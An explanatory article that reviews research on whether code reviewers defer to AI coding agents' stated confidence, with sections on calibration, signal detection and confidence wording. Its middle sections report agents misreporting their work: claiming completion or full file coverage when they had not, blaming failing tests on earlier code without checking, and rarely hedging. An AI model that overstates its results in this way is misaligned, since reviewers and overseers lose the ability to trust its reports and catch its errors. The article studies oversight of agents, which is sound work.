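# Do human reviewers defer to an AI agent's confidence when they check its code or self-modifications?

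## What it means to defer, and how it is measured

AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that take a task in ordinary language, edit the files of a software project and submit the result for inclusion. In many projects a person must approve the submission before it takes effect, and this review is often the last check on the agent's work. Reviewers rarely judge the code alone, because the agent also supplies a written account of the change, in which it usually describes the work as finished and correct. That account may lead reviewers to accept code they would otherwise have rejected. If the code is an ordinary bug fix, the result is a bug in the software. The harm may be greater if it is a self-modification, a change that the agent proposes to its own code, tools, standing instructions, memory or training, or to those of its successor.

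Most of the vocabulary for describing deference comes from psychologists and engineers, who asked much the same question about autopilots and alarms long before agents wrote code.

### One pull request from task to merge

In a hypothetical case, a billing program drops the last invoice of the month for customers whose time zone is ahead of the server's. A developer assigns the bug report to an agent, which reads the project's files, changes four lines in a date comparison, adds a test, runs the test suite and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a description, submitted for review before the project merges it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as able to inspect repositories, create branches and open or update pull requests with varying amounts of human direction.

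The reviewer, a colleague with twenty minutes before a meeting, starts with the description, which reads, "Fixes the missing invoice. All tests pass." The first sentence claims success without hedging, and the second makes that claim sound firmer, though neither gives a percentage. The reviewer can check the claim about the tests, because many projects run continuous integration, a service that reruns the test suite on every proposed change. A pass there is evidence about the code, whereas the agent's sentence only reports such evidence and may be wrong if the agent ran half the suite. Even a real pass is limited evidence, because the agent wrote the new test and may have tested the wrong thing. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that once a generated change has passed continuous integration, there is no objective way left to establish whether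 the reviewer understands it.

Some tools might attach a number, such as "confidence: 95%". The reviewer then asks whether the fix also covers customers whose local time is behind the server's, and the agent says it does, in the same even tone it would use if the answer were false. The reviewer approves the change, and the project merges it.

Stated confidence can be a number, a sentence such as "this fixes the bug", or a flat claim of success. Agents present it in quite different ways. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that OpenAI Codex often used headers and lists, while Cursor used more polite phrases. None of the eleven features they measured captured how sure the agent sounds. Researchers observed long ago, though, that wording can matter. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee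 and See (2004) cite work in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and software that used "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones.

### Deference and its neighbours

A reviewer defers to an agent when they let what it says shift their verdict towards the agent's by more than the statement justifies as evidence. The older literature uses several similar terms with different meanings.

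In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and reviewers could plausibly learn to ignore a coding agent that similarly announced success too often. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate without due regard for the people left with the remaining work. A firm that runs many more agents but leaves the same few developers to approve the output would seem to be an example.

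In code review, over-reliance (which some papers call over-compliance) means accepting an incorrect AI proposal, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe the outcome of a review, not the reviewer's reason for it, so they don't measure deference directly. A reviewer can over-rely without deferring, for example by reading every line and missing a bug they would have missed however the agent described the code. A reviewer who approves a patch purely because the agent sounded certain has deferred, but this doesn't count as over-reliance if the patch happens to be correct.

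Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which leads people to accept its errors or miss its omissions. Spinellis's examples from code are accepting a duplicated routine and failing to notice a missing error handler. Complacency is closer to a failure to watch. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately, but the paper proposed a single account based on attention. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, kept a working distinction: incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. In the invoice case,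 a reviewer shows automation bias by believing a false "this fixes the bug", and complacency by never looking for a second faulty date comparison because the agent did not mention one.

Anchoring happens when a judgement or number that someone sees early pulls their own later judgement towards it. It does not require trust, since a reviewer who thinks an AI's stated confidence of "95%" is nonsense may still start from that number and adjust too little. Because of anchoring, the order of steps in a review matters. In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI's verdict, explanation or confidence before forming a verdict. In independent-judgement-first review, the reviewer records a provisional verdict before seeing the AI's.

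Trust is also distinct from deference. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with workload, time and effort affecting whether one leads to the other. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% of them rated their initial trust in AI-authored pull requests lower than in human-authored ones. That finding concerns attitudes, and a sceptical developer may still approve a change late in the day because a proper check would take an hour.

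### Why agreeing with a confident agent can be right

An agent's confidence is sometimes good evidence that its code works. Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches work, and that the agent writes "this fixes the bug" on 80% of the working patches and 40% of the broken ones, hedging on the rest. Out of 100 patches, 48 working ones and 16 broken ones would carry the confident sentence, so 75% of the confident patches would work, compared with 33% of the hedged ones. A reviewer who treated the two groups alike would be ignoring useful evidence. But if the agent wrote the same sentence on every patch, the chance that a patch works would stay at 60%, and the sentence would not be evidence either way.

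The usefulness of an agent's stated confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the changes it gives 80% confidence work. (Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's real capability.) Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct work from incorrect work, whatever its average level. An agent that gives 99% to its working patches and 90% to its broken ones is badly calibrated, since none of the patches given 90% work, but it discriminates perfectly, and a reviewer who had learned the pattern could use it to identify the broken patches. Agents that have been measured tend to be overconfident, so it is risky to take their numbers literally.

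### What a test of deference needs

A test has to separate the effect of the agent's stated confidence from the effect of the code's quality. The experimenter takes some patches known to be correct and some known to be incorrect, and writes two descriptions of each, one with high confidence and one with low. The experimenter then randomly gives each reviewer one of the two descriptions. The code is the same in both cases, so any difference in acceptance comes from the wording. Combining correct or incorrect code with high or low confidence gives four cells, and the figures for them below are invented.

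| | Low stated confidence | High stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept correct patches | 80% | 90% |
| Reviewers accept incorrect patches | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.16 | −0.64 |

Confident wording might look helpful in a study that used only correct patches, because acceptance would rise by ten points. A study that used only incorrect patches would show a twenty-point rise in mistaken acceptances but not the increase in correct patches accepted. Apparently nobody has yet run a test that includes both kinds of patch, using a coding agent's stated confidence and developers who judge whole pull requests.

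The bottom two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Call the acceptance of a correct patch a hit, with rate H, and the acceptance of an incorrect patch a false alarm, with rate F. The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

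c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 30% becomes −0.524. d' is the Z value of the reviewers' acceptance rate for good patches minus the Z value of their acceptance rate for bad ones. A d' of zero means reviewers cannot tell good patches from bad. The threshold c is the average of the two Z values with the sign flipped, so a lower c means reviewers ask for less evidence before they approve.

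At low confidence, d' is 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37, and c is minus half of 0.842 − 0.524, or −0.16. At high confidence, Z(H) is 1.282 and Z(F) is 0, so d' is 1.28 and c is −0.64. These reviewers can still tell good patches from bad almost as well as before, but they require less evidence to accept a patch. If the confident wording had made them stop reading the code, d' would have dropped sharply. Reviewers who aren't reading need more time or attention, whereas these reviewers need a way to keep their standard steady.

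Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If half the patches are correct, the high-confidence reviewers make the right call 70% of the time instead of 75%. If four in five are correct, their accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, even though they merge ten bad patches per hundred reviewed instead of six. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is, and the benefit or harm of each outcome. If a bad merge can take down a payment system, the harm from the extra bad merges may well outweigh the gain in accuracy.

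### How much of a shift is too much

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses the same theory to show that an ideal human working with an automated classifier should apply a lenient threshold when the system signals and a strict one when it does not. A lower threshold after a confident statement therefore does not by itself show deference, which depends on how much lower the threshold is.

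In the standard model, d' multiplied by c is the logarithm of the minimum strength of evidence a reviewer needs to accept a patch. With the invented figures, that required strength falls by a factor of about 1.8 between low and high confidence. The fall is exactly the right size if confident patches have 1.8 times the odds of being correct that hedged ones have (73% correct against 60%, for instance), the costs of error stay the same, and the agent's confidence reflects something the reviewer has not already seen in the code. For the agent described earlier, whose confident patches worked 75% of the time and whose hedged ones worked 33% of the time, the odds differ by a factor of six, so these reviewers would be adjusting too little. If an agent sounds certain about everything, its confidence doesn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones, so the whole shift is deference.

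When an experiment assigns an agent's stated confidence at random, that confidence carries no information about the code, so it doesn't justify any shift in a reviewer's judgment. But participants may not know this, and they may be applying a sensible habit from working with agents whose confidence is informative. A well-run experiment therefore measures how much stated confidence sways reviewers, but calling that effect an error also requires knowing how informative confidence is in the agents people actually review.

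Benk and Miller found a shift of this general kind. In their online experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those who worked alone, depending on the design, while sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups. The parallel with code review is imperfect because the threshold measured readiness to say a theme was present, and the AI could recommend either answer, whereas an agent that submits a patch is nearly always recommending acceptance. The people working alone were also very cautious, so a lower threshold was not obviously worse.

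People can also give AI advice too little weight. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of misinformation. When AI advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Using the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which suggest that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. Deference therefore needs to be tested for rather than assumed.

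### What each kind of evidence can establish

Tests of agents' self-assessment measure how reliable an agent's confident statements are, but they involve no reviewers. Experiments outside software can vary an AI's confidence while holding everything else fixed, so they support causal claims, but their participants judge word puzzles or skin lesions and have no test suite to run. Experiments with developers study the right people and material, but they usually vary something other than confidence, such as a provenance label, which tells the reviewer whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

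Records of real reviews are large and realistic, but they don't show the same code with two different descriptions. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43% of GitHub Copilot's. Codex wrote more structured descriptions, but it also made smaller changes, and Watanabe and colleagues say their data support no causal claim. A merge also doesn't show how involved the reviewers were. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement. Review comments help somewhat. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that reading them closely can recover some of the reasons behind a decision, at least where a reviewer wrote them down.

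Surveys reveal reasons that nobody wrote down, but only as reviewers understand them, and people are unlikely to notice their own anchoring. Case reports of agents changing themselves can show that an approval failed and how, but not how often this happens.

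## How accurate coding agents are about their own work

Researchers usually measure an agent's calibration by its expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions of similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent submits ten patches, reporting 90% confidence in six and 60% in the other four. If three of the six work and one of the four does, the gaps are 40 and 35 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38.

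AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Four of the ten patches are correct and six are incorrect, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch. The correct patch has higher confidence in nine pairs and ties in twelve, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 24, or 0.625.

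A reviewer who knew this agent's record could subtract 38 percentage points from each of its confidence estimates. The estimates would then be 52% and 22%, against true success rates of 50% and 25%, and the ECE would fall to about 0.02. The AUROC would stay at 0.625 because the subtraction doesn't change the patches' ranking. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct once its size is known, but weak discrimination is not. An agent that gave all ten patches 40% would have an ECE of zero, but its estimates wouldn't help a reviewer find the four that work.

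### Asking an agent whether a patch works

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and discrimination on 100 tasks randomly chosen from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks need substantial changes across several files. Agents built on three models wrote the patches. A second agent, running on the same model as the one that wrote the patch, then estimated the probability that the patch would succeed. It could read files and search the project's history, but could not run or change the code.

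The second agent made estimates before the work, when it saw only the task and the untouched project, and afterwards, when it saw the finished patch. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
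| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The predictions made after the work were between 34 and 55 points too high, and they barely separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which is compatible with anything from no discrimination to a modest amount. Large errors were also more common for failing patches than for working ones. Across all models and methods, the assessing agents gave a 70% or higher chance of success in 62% of their predictions about failing patches, but gave less than 30% in only 11% of their predictions about working ones.

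Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell successes from failures. All three did slightly better at this before the work, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the assessor. For one task, adding a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser, the assessing agent first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch's author would need to know an exact name inside the Chromium browser code. After reading a tidy-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

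The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. Average confidence fell steadily, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended below its true success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the run succeeded, and Claude's fell further on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38). Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. For the other two models, falling confidence would have been a poor reason to stop the agent.

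Looking for bugs helped, though in different ways for different models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost of assessing a patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch that failed was a one-line change that added a field to a search. The ordinary assessor gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting assessor followed the data further, found that a later function dropped the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

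For GPT, however, the prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12). A reviewer could get about the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from the original predictions, and a standard statistical recalibration of those predictions brought the ECE down to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing patches, as it should, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent that wrote the patch, which must act as a hostile reviewer of its own work up to three times after submitting it.

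The three models were usually wrong even when they agreed, so asking all of them would not have given a reviewer a reliable answer. When asked before the work whether a task would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, and their shared prediction was right in only 13% of those. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Does this apply to the agent that wrote the code?

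Kaddour and colleagues measured how well a model judges a patch without the context of having written it. The agent that wrote the patch may have run the code and seen which attempts failed, which could make it a better judge, but it has also settled on an answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence in their own actions consistently exceeded their success rate under three prompting methods. The paper attributes this to agents justifying actions they have already committed to, although it found the confidence scores useful for ranking.

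A small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues suggests that authorship is not the whole explanation. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches worked more often across the full set of tasks, so both models' ratings may reflect better code rather than favouritism. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

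The problem may also go deeper than what agents write in their assessments. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested uncertainty measures on four small open models, many of them based on the probabilities the models assigned to each piece of code as they generated it. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. These models wrote short functions rather than whole pull requests, so the numbers may not carry over to larger agents, but they give little reason to think that a reliable sense of correctness is sitting inside the model waiting for a better prompt. (The paper did find differences between passing and failing code in the models' internal states, which might eventually support a better measure.)

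The numerical estimates are a reasonable guide to how well these models can judge code, but only an indirect guide to how accurate claims like "this fixes the bug" are. Agents' behavior when they finish a task is better evidence of that.

### What the author's tests and claims are worth

An agent's claim that "all tests pass" sounds like firmer evidence than a probability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this claim in *FEATUREARC* with ten recent agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built 73 software features in two to ten stages, extending its own earlier code each time. The agent could write and run tests, but the researchers also ran a separate set of hidden tests and never told it the results of those hidden tests.

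The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their last self-test passing. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing self-test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the comparison, the hidden pass rate was almost the same after a passing self-test (68.6%) as after a failing one (68.1%). GPT-6 Astra's self-tests were somewhat more informative, with a hidden pass rate of 54.5% after a passing self-test and 46.4% after a failing one.

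Whether the earlier code worked mattered much more than whether the agent's self-test passed. When the previous stage had passed, agents passed the hidden tests for the next stage 70.2% of the time, and 71.3% of the time when their self-test passed. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. Agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, so a reviewer could rarely learn of it from their reports.

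Agents can test for the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed, and the stage just before had not failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures. The hidden tests were mostly fair. In a sample of 60 such stages, the first expectation the code failed to meet was stated in or implied by the specifications in 46, and implied by the existing code in the other 14.

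Reviewers should also be careful with agents' explanations of failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failure, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the explanations were presumably right, since nearly half of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

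An agent that submits a patch implies that it considers the work ready, even if it doesn't say so. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that people have checked. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, and 44% of its patches worked. On 19 of the tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. Mehta calls this pattern silent semantic failure because nothing crashes and the work looks finished.

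GPT-5 always submitted something, so a submission was no evidence of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted on 70% of runs and solved the task on 50%, so about 71% of the patches it submitted worked. Mehta calls the runs without a submission honest failures, which seems generous because Gemini may have been stuck in a loop rather than aware that it had no good answer. A simple detector for repeated commands flagged every task on which it never submitted anything.

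Running the agent again does not help much in catching its mistakes. For almost every task, either all five runs succeeded or all five failed, so when the runs agree, the agent has often made the same mistake five times. In another test, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but left the original bug report in place. The four models still edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

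Coding agents often give inaccurate reports in real working sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The count includes errors such as miscounting the items on a to-do list, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the code was wrong. They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported, and found that 69.3% overstated success. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. The tests had passed, but they didn't check where the changes were pushed.

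A reviewer may also rely on an agent's account of how much it checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and compared their final reports with logs of the files they had opened. Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, and in 409 of those they explicitly claimed full coverage. That claim would have been false more often than true even if agents had also made it in all 366 complete runs. The more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

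Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects the researchers had planted, so their admissions were a useful warning. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, and agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates probably overstate the problem in routine work.

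Claims of completion are much more reliable on easy tasks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents tasks in small repositories where they usually passed over 90% of the hidden tests. Of 209 final messages that claimed completion, 11 accompanied code that passed fewer than half of those tests. All 11 came from Codex CLI, running gpt-6.1-sol, after Dhuri added a file of coding rules to the project. One rule required a key that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the key and its own tests passed, but the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of the rules. The 11 messages came from only four sequences of tasks, and the first message in each sequence mentioned the new requirement, so a reviewer who read it closely could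 have caught the problem.

Agents overclaim, but it is less clear why. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave agents 20 tasks in business software and found that the agents almost always reported success. They suggest that agents get feedback on some mistakes but not others. A misspelled field name causes an error that the agent can see, while buying from the wrong supplier does not. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, although they did not test this. Both explanations could be true, and neither gives a reason to expect an agent to be more hesitant when it has misunderstood the task.

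### How far a confident statement should move a reviewer

Suppose 35% of an agent's patches work, as GPT's did in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, and the agent is confident about 72% of its failing patches and 90% of its working ones. The 72% is the share of failing patches that ordinary assessors in that study rated at 70% or higher. The paper does not give the matching figure for working patches, so the 90% is an assumption.

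Out of 100 patches, 35 work and the agent is confident about 31.5 of them. It is also confident about 46.8 of the 65 that fail. The chance that a confident patch works is then:

31.5 / (31.5 + 46.8) = 40%

The agent's confidence has raised the chance of success by only five points. Even if the agent were confident about every working patch, instead of the assumed 90%, the chance would rise only to 43%, so the assumption does not explain the small gain. The assumption also roughly matches the measured discrimination. A confident-or-hedged signal with these rates has an AUROC of 0.59, close to GPT's 0.58 and higher than the other two models' scores.

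Hedging would be more informative. The agent hedges on 3.5 working patches and 18.2 failing ones, so a hedged patch has a 16% chance of working. Reviewers should take doubt seriously when it comes from an agent that rarely expresses it.

The table compares this agent with two others, assuming all three have a 35% success rate. The second agent's rate of confident failures is the 45% that Kaddour and colleagues found with the bug-hunting prompt, and the third agent is invented.

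| | Confident about working patches | Confident about failing patches | Chance a confident patch works | Chance a hedged patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assessment | 90% | 72% | 40% | 16% |
| After looking for bugs | 90% | 45% | 52% | 9% |
| Strong discrimination | 90% | 10% | 83% | 6% |

The result in the middle row is optimistic, because the bug-hunting prompt also lowered confidence in patches that worked. Still, it suggests that the way someone asks an agent for its confidence can change how useful the answer is.

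The success rate matters as well. If 90% of the patches worked, as might happen on simple tasks, a patch the first agent was confident in would have a 92% chance of working. A reviewer might reasonably approve most of that agent's patches because of its record on similar tasks, but its confidence would add only two percentage points.

Out of every 100 patches, the third agent would be confident about 38, of which 6 or 7 would be wrong, and would hedge on 62, of which 3 or 4 would work. The reviewer could therefore send back most of the hedged patches and spend the time saved on the confident ones, which would still need checking wherever a one-in-six chance of merging a bad patch was too high.

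## Experiments on stated confidence outside software

A confident statement from most of the agents that researchers have measured should influence a reviewer only slightly. Experiments on how much such statements actually influence people come mainly from outside software, with participants who took advice on trivia, medical questions, logic puzzles and news claims. Confident wording may make people agree with the adviser more often, change how many of their decisions are correct, or make them surer of whatever they decide. The experiments measure all three outcomes, which don't always change together.

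### Confident human advisers

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In 2004, Price and Stone asked people to compare two financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the outcomes justified, and participants tended to prefer that adviser and to think he or she knew more. The heuristic is sensible as long as people who know more also sound surer, which is often the case.

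Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that the advantage of confidence can reverse. In their mock trials, participants at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. Once they learned that the witness had got a detail wrong, they found a witness more credible if the witness had been unsure about that detail. Being unsure about the detail that turned out to be wrong shows good discrimination.

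The reversal depends on someone finding the mistake. A developer who merges a broken patch may not hear about the bug for months, and by then may not remember how the agent described the patch.

### Confident, plain and hedged answers

A language model can give the same answer in any tone, so researchers can vary the tone alone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, did this with a trivia game about little-known capital cities. An AI called Marvin began each answer with a phrase that was confident ("I'm certain it's"), hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") or plain ("The answer is"). The rest of the answer was hidden, so participants could judge only by the opening phrase. For each question, they chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later.

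The 25 participants judged 106 questions each. They relied on nearly 90% of the confident answers and nearly 90% of the plain ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

The result for plain answers may matter most for code review. On this evidence, a reviewer is likely to read a description like "Fixes the missing invoice" as a confident claim, even though it contains no word about certainty. If so, deleting words like "definitely" from an agent's descriptions would change very little, and only adding a hedge would make a reviewer check more carefully.

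Zhou and colleagues also found a possible reason why models so rarely hedge. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. A public reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training against scores like these would teach a model to hedge less. The language models in that paper date from 2023, and companies have since changed their training methods. But the recent coding agents described earlier still report success far more often than they achieve it.

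The effect of a phrase also depends on how confident the model usually sounds. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people answer the same 30 geography questions with help from two models. Both models used the same moderate phrases, but one also used confident phrases and the other also used hedged ones. People relied on the moderate phrases less often when they came from the usually confident model. The paper's text gives the rates as 49% and 54%, while its results table gives 52.4% and 57.4%, but the gap is five points in both. For the phrase "I'm pretty sure it's" alone, the gap was 20 points.

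People relied more on moderate phrases from the hesitant model than from the confident one, even though they rated the hesitant model less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35) and fewer were willing to work with it again (39.8%, against 74%). A moderate phrase probably sounded firmer alongside hedges than alongside "I'm certain".

The evidence for the five-point gap is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The very large test statistic appears to come from treating 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as independent observations. Fifty people who each judged 20 moderate phrases from each model would provide about 1,000 judgements per model, so a five-point gap would be only a little over two standard errors. Still, the direction of the gap makes sense for code review. If an agent that nearly always claims success writes "this should fix the bug", a reviewer would be right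 to read the phrase as a warning.

Reliance also varied by subject in a separate *REL-A.I* experiment. People relied on moderate phrases 58% to 60% of the time in mathematics and algebra, and 50% to 53% of the time in philosophy, religion and law. They may have assumed that computers are good at calculation. Reviewers could easily assume the same about code, although the experiment did not include any.

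Language makes a larger difference. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play the trivia game half in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of the three languages. Participants relied on confident phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to ignore a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is more routine in polite speech. The English figure is well below the roughly 90% in the earlier experiments, but the participants and phrases were different, so it isn't evidence that people have grown more sceptical.

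Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased people's trust, so expressing more certainty does not always increase trust.

### What happens when people learn the answers

The trivia players in the first experiment never found out whether Marvin was right. Zhou and colleagues therefore recruited three more groups of 25 players, who played 50 rounds and got feedback after each one. A player gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on an incorrect one, and scored zero for choosing to look the answer up.

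For one group, Marvin was confident when correct and hedged when incorrect. These players learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. For another group, Marvin gave five confident but incorrect answers during the first 20 rounds and then became reliable. In those 20 rounds, only 66% of the confident answers were correct, but players relied on 81% of them, including 73% of the incorrect ones.

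This was not necessarily a mistake, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as over-reliance. A player who relied on every confident answer would have earned an average of 0.32 points per question (0.66 gained minus 0.34 lost), while a player who looked everything up would have earned nothing. The players could rarely tell which confident answers were false, so their best policy was to rely on all of them, and they relied on slightly too few.

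These players' later errors are harder to excuse, because Marvin's wording was a perfect guide again in the last 30 rounds. They still made the right choice only 86% of the time. They seldom relied on hedged answers (9% of the time), so most of their errors were probably refusals of confident answers that were now correct. Like the witness in the mock trial, Marvin had lost credibility, and 30 reliable rounds did not fully restore it.

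Hedging correct answers did no such lasting harm. A third group saw five correct but hedged answers, and made the right choice 66% of the time in the early rounds and 98% later. All these figures come from small groups, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones. That may also have removed some of the people most misled by Marvin's false confidence.

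People seem to need this kind of explicit feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked repeatedly with AI advisers, some of which argued for false answers. Participants took an adviser's record into account only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

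A reviewer gets fast feedback when an agent claims that all tests pass and continuous integration then fails. The reviewer gets no such feedback when the agent misreads the requirements and writes tests to match. Reviewers may therefore learn to distrust an agent's claims about tests but keep believing its claims about bugs, even if both are equally unreliable.

### Whether hedging leads to better decisions

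Getting people to agree with an AI less often helps only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging in a pre-registered experiment with 404 people, using medical questions. They found that hedges reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, and that first-person hedges worked best. In *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance that draws on the experiment, Microsoft offers "I am not entirely certain that…" as a model phrase but cautions that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire.

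*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without making their judgments more accurate. The results may differ because of which answers the AI hedged on. If an AI hedges mostly on its wrong answers, people who heed the hedges will do better. If it hedges on right and wrong answers at about the same rate, as several coding agents nearly do when they estimate their chances of success, people will reject more of both.

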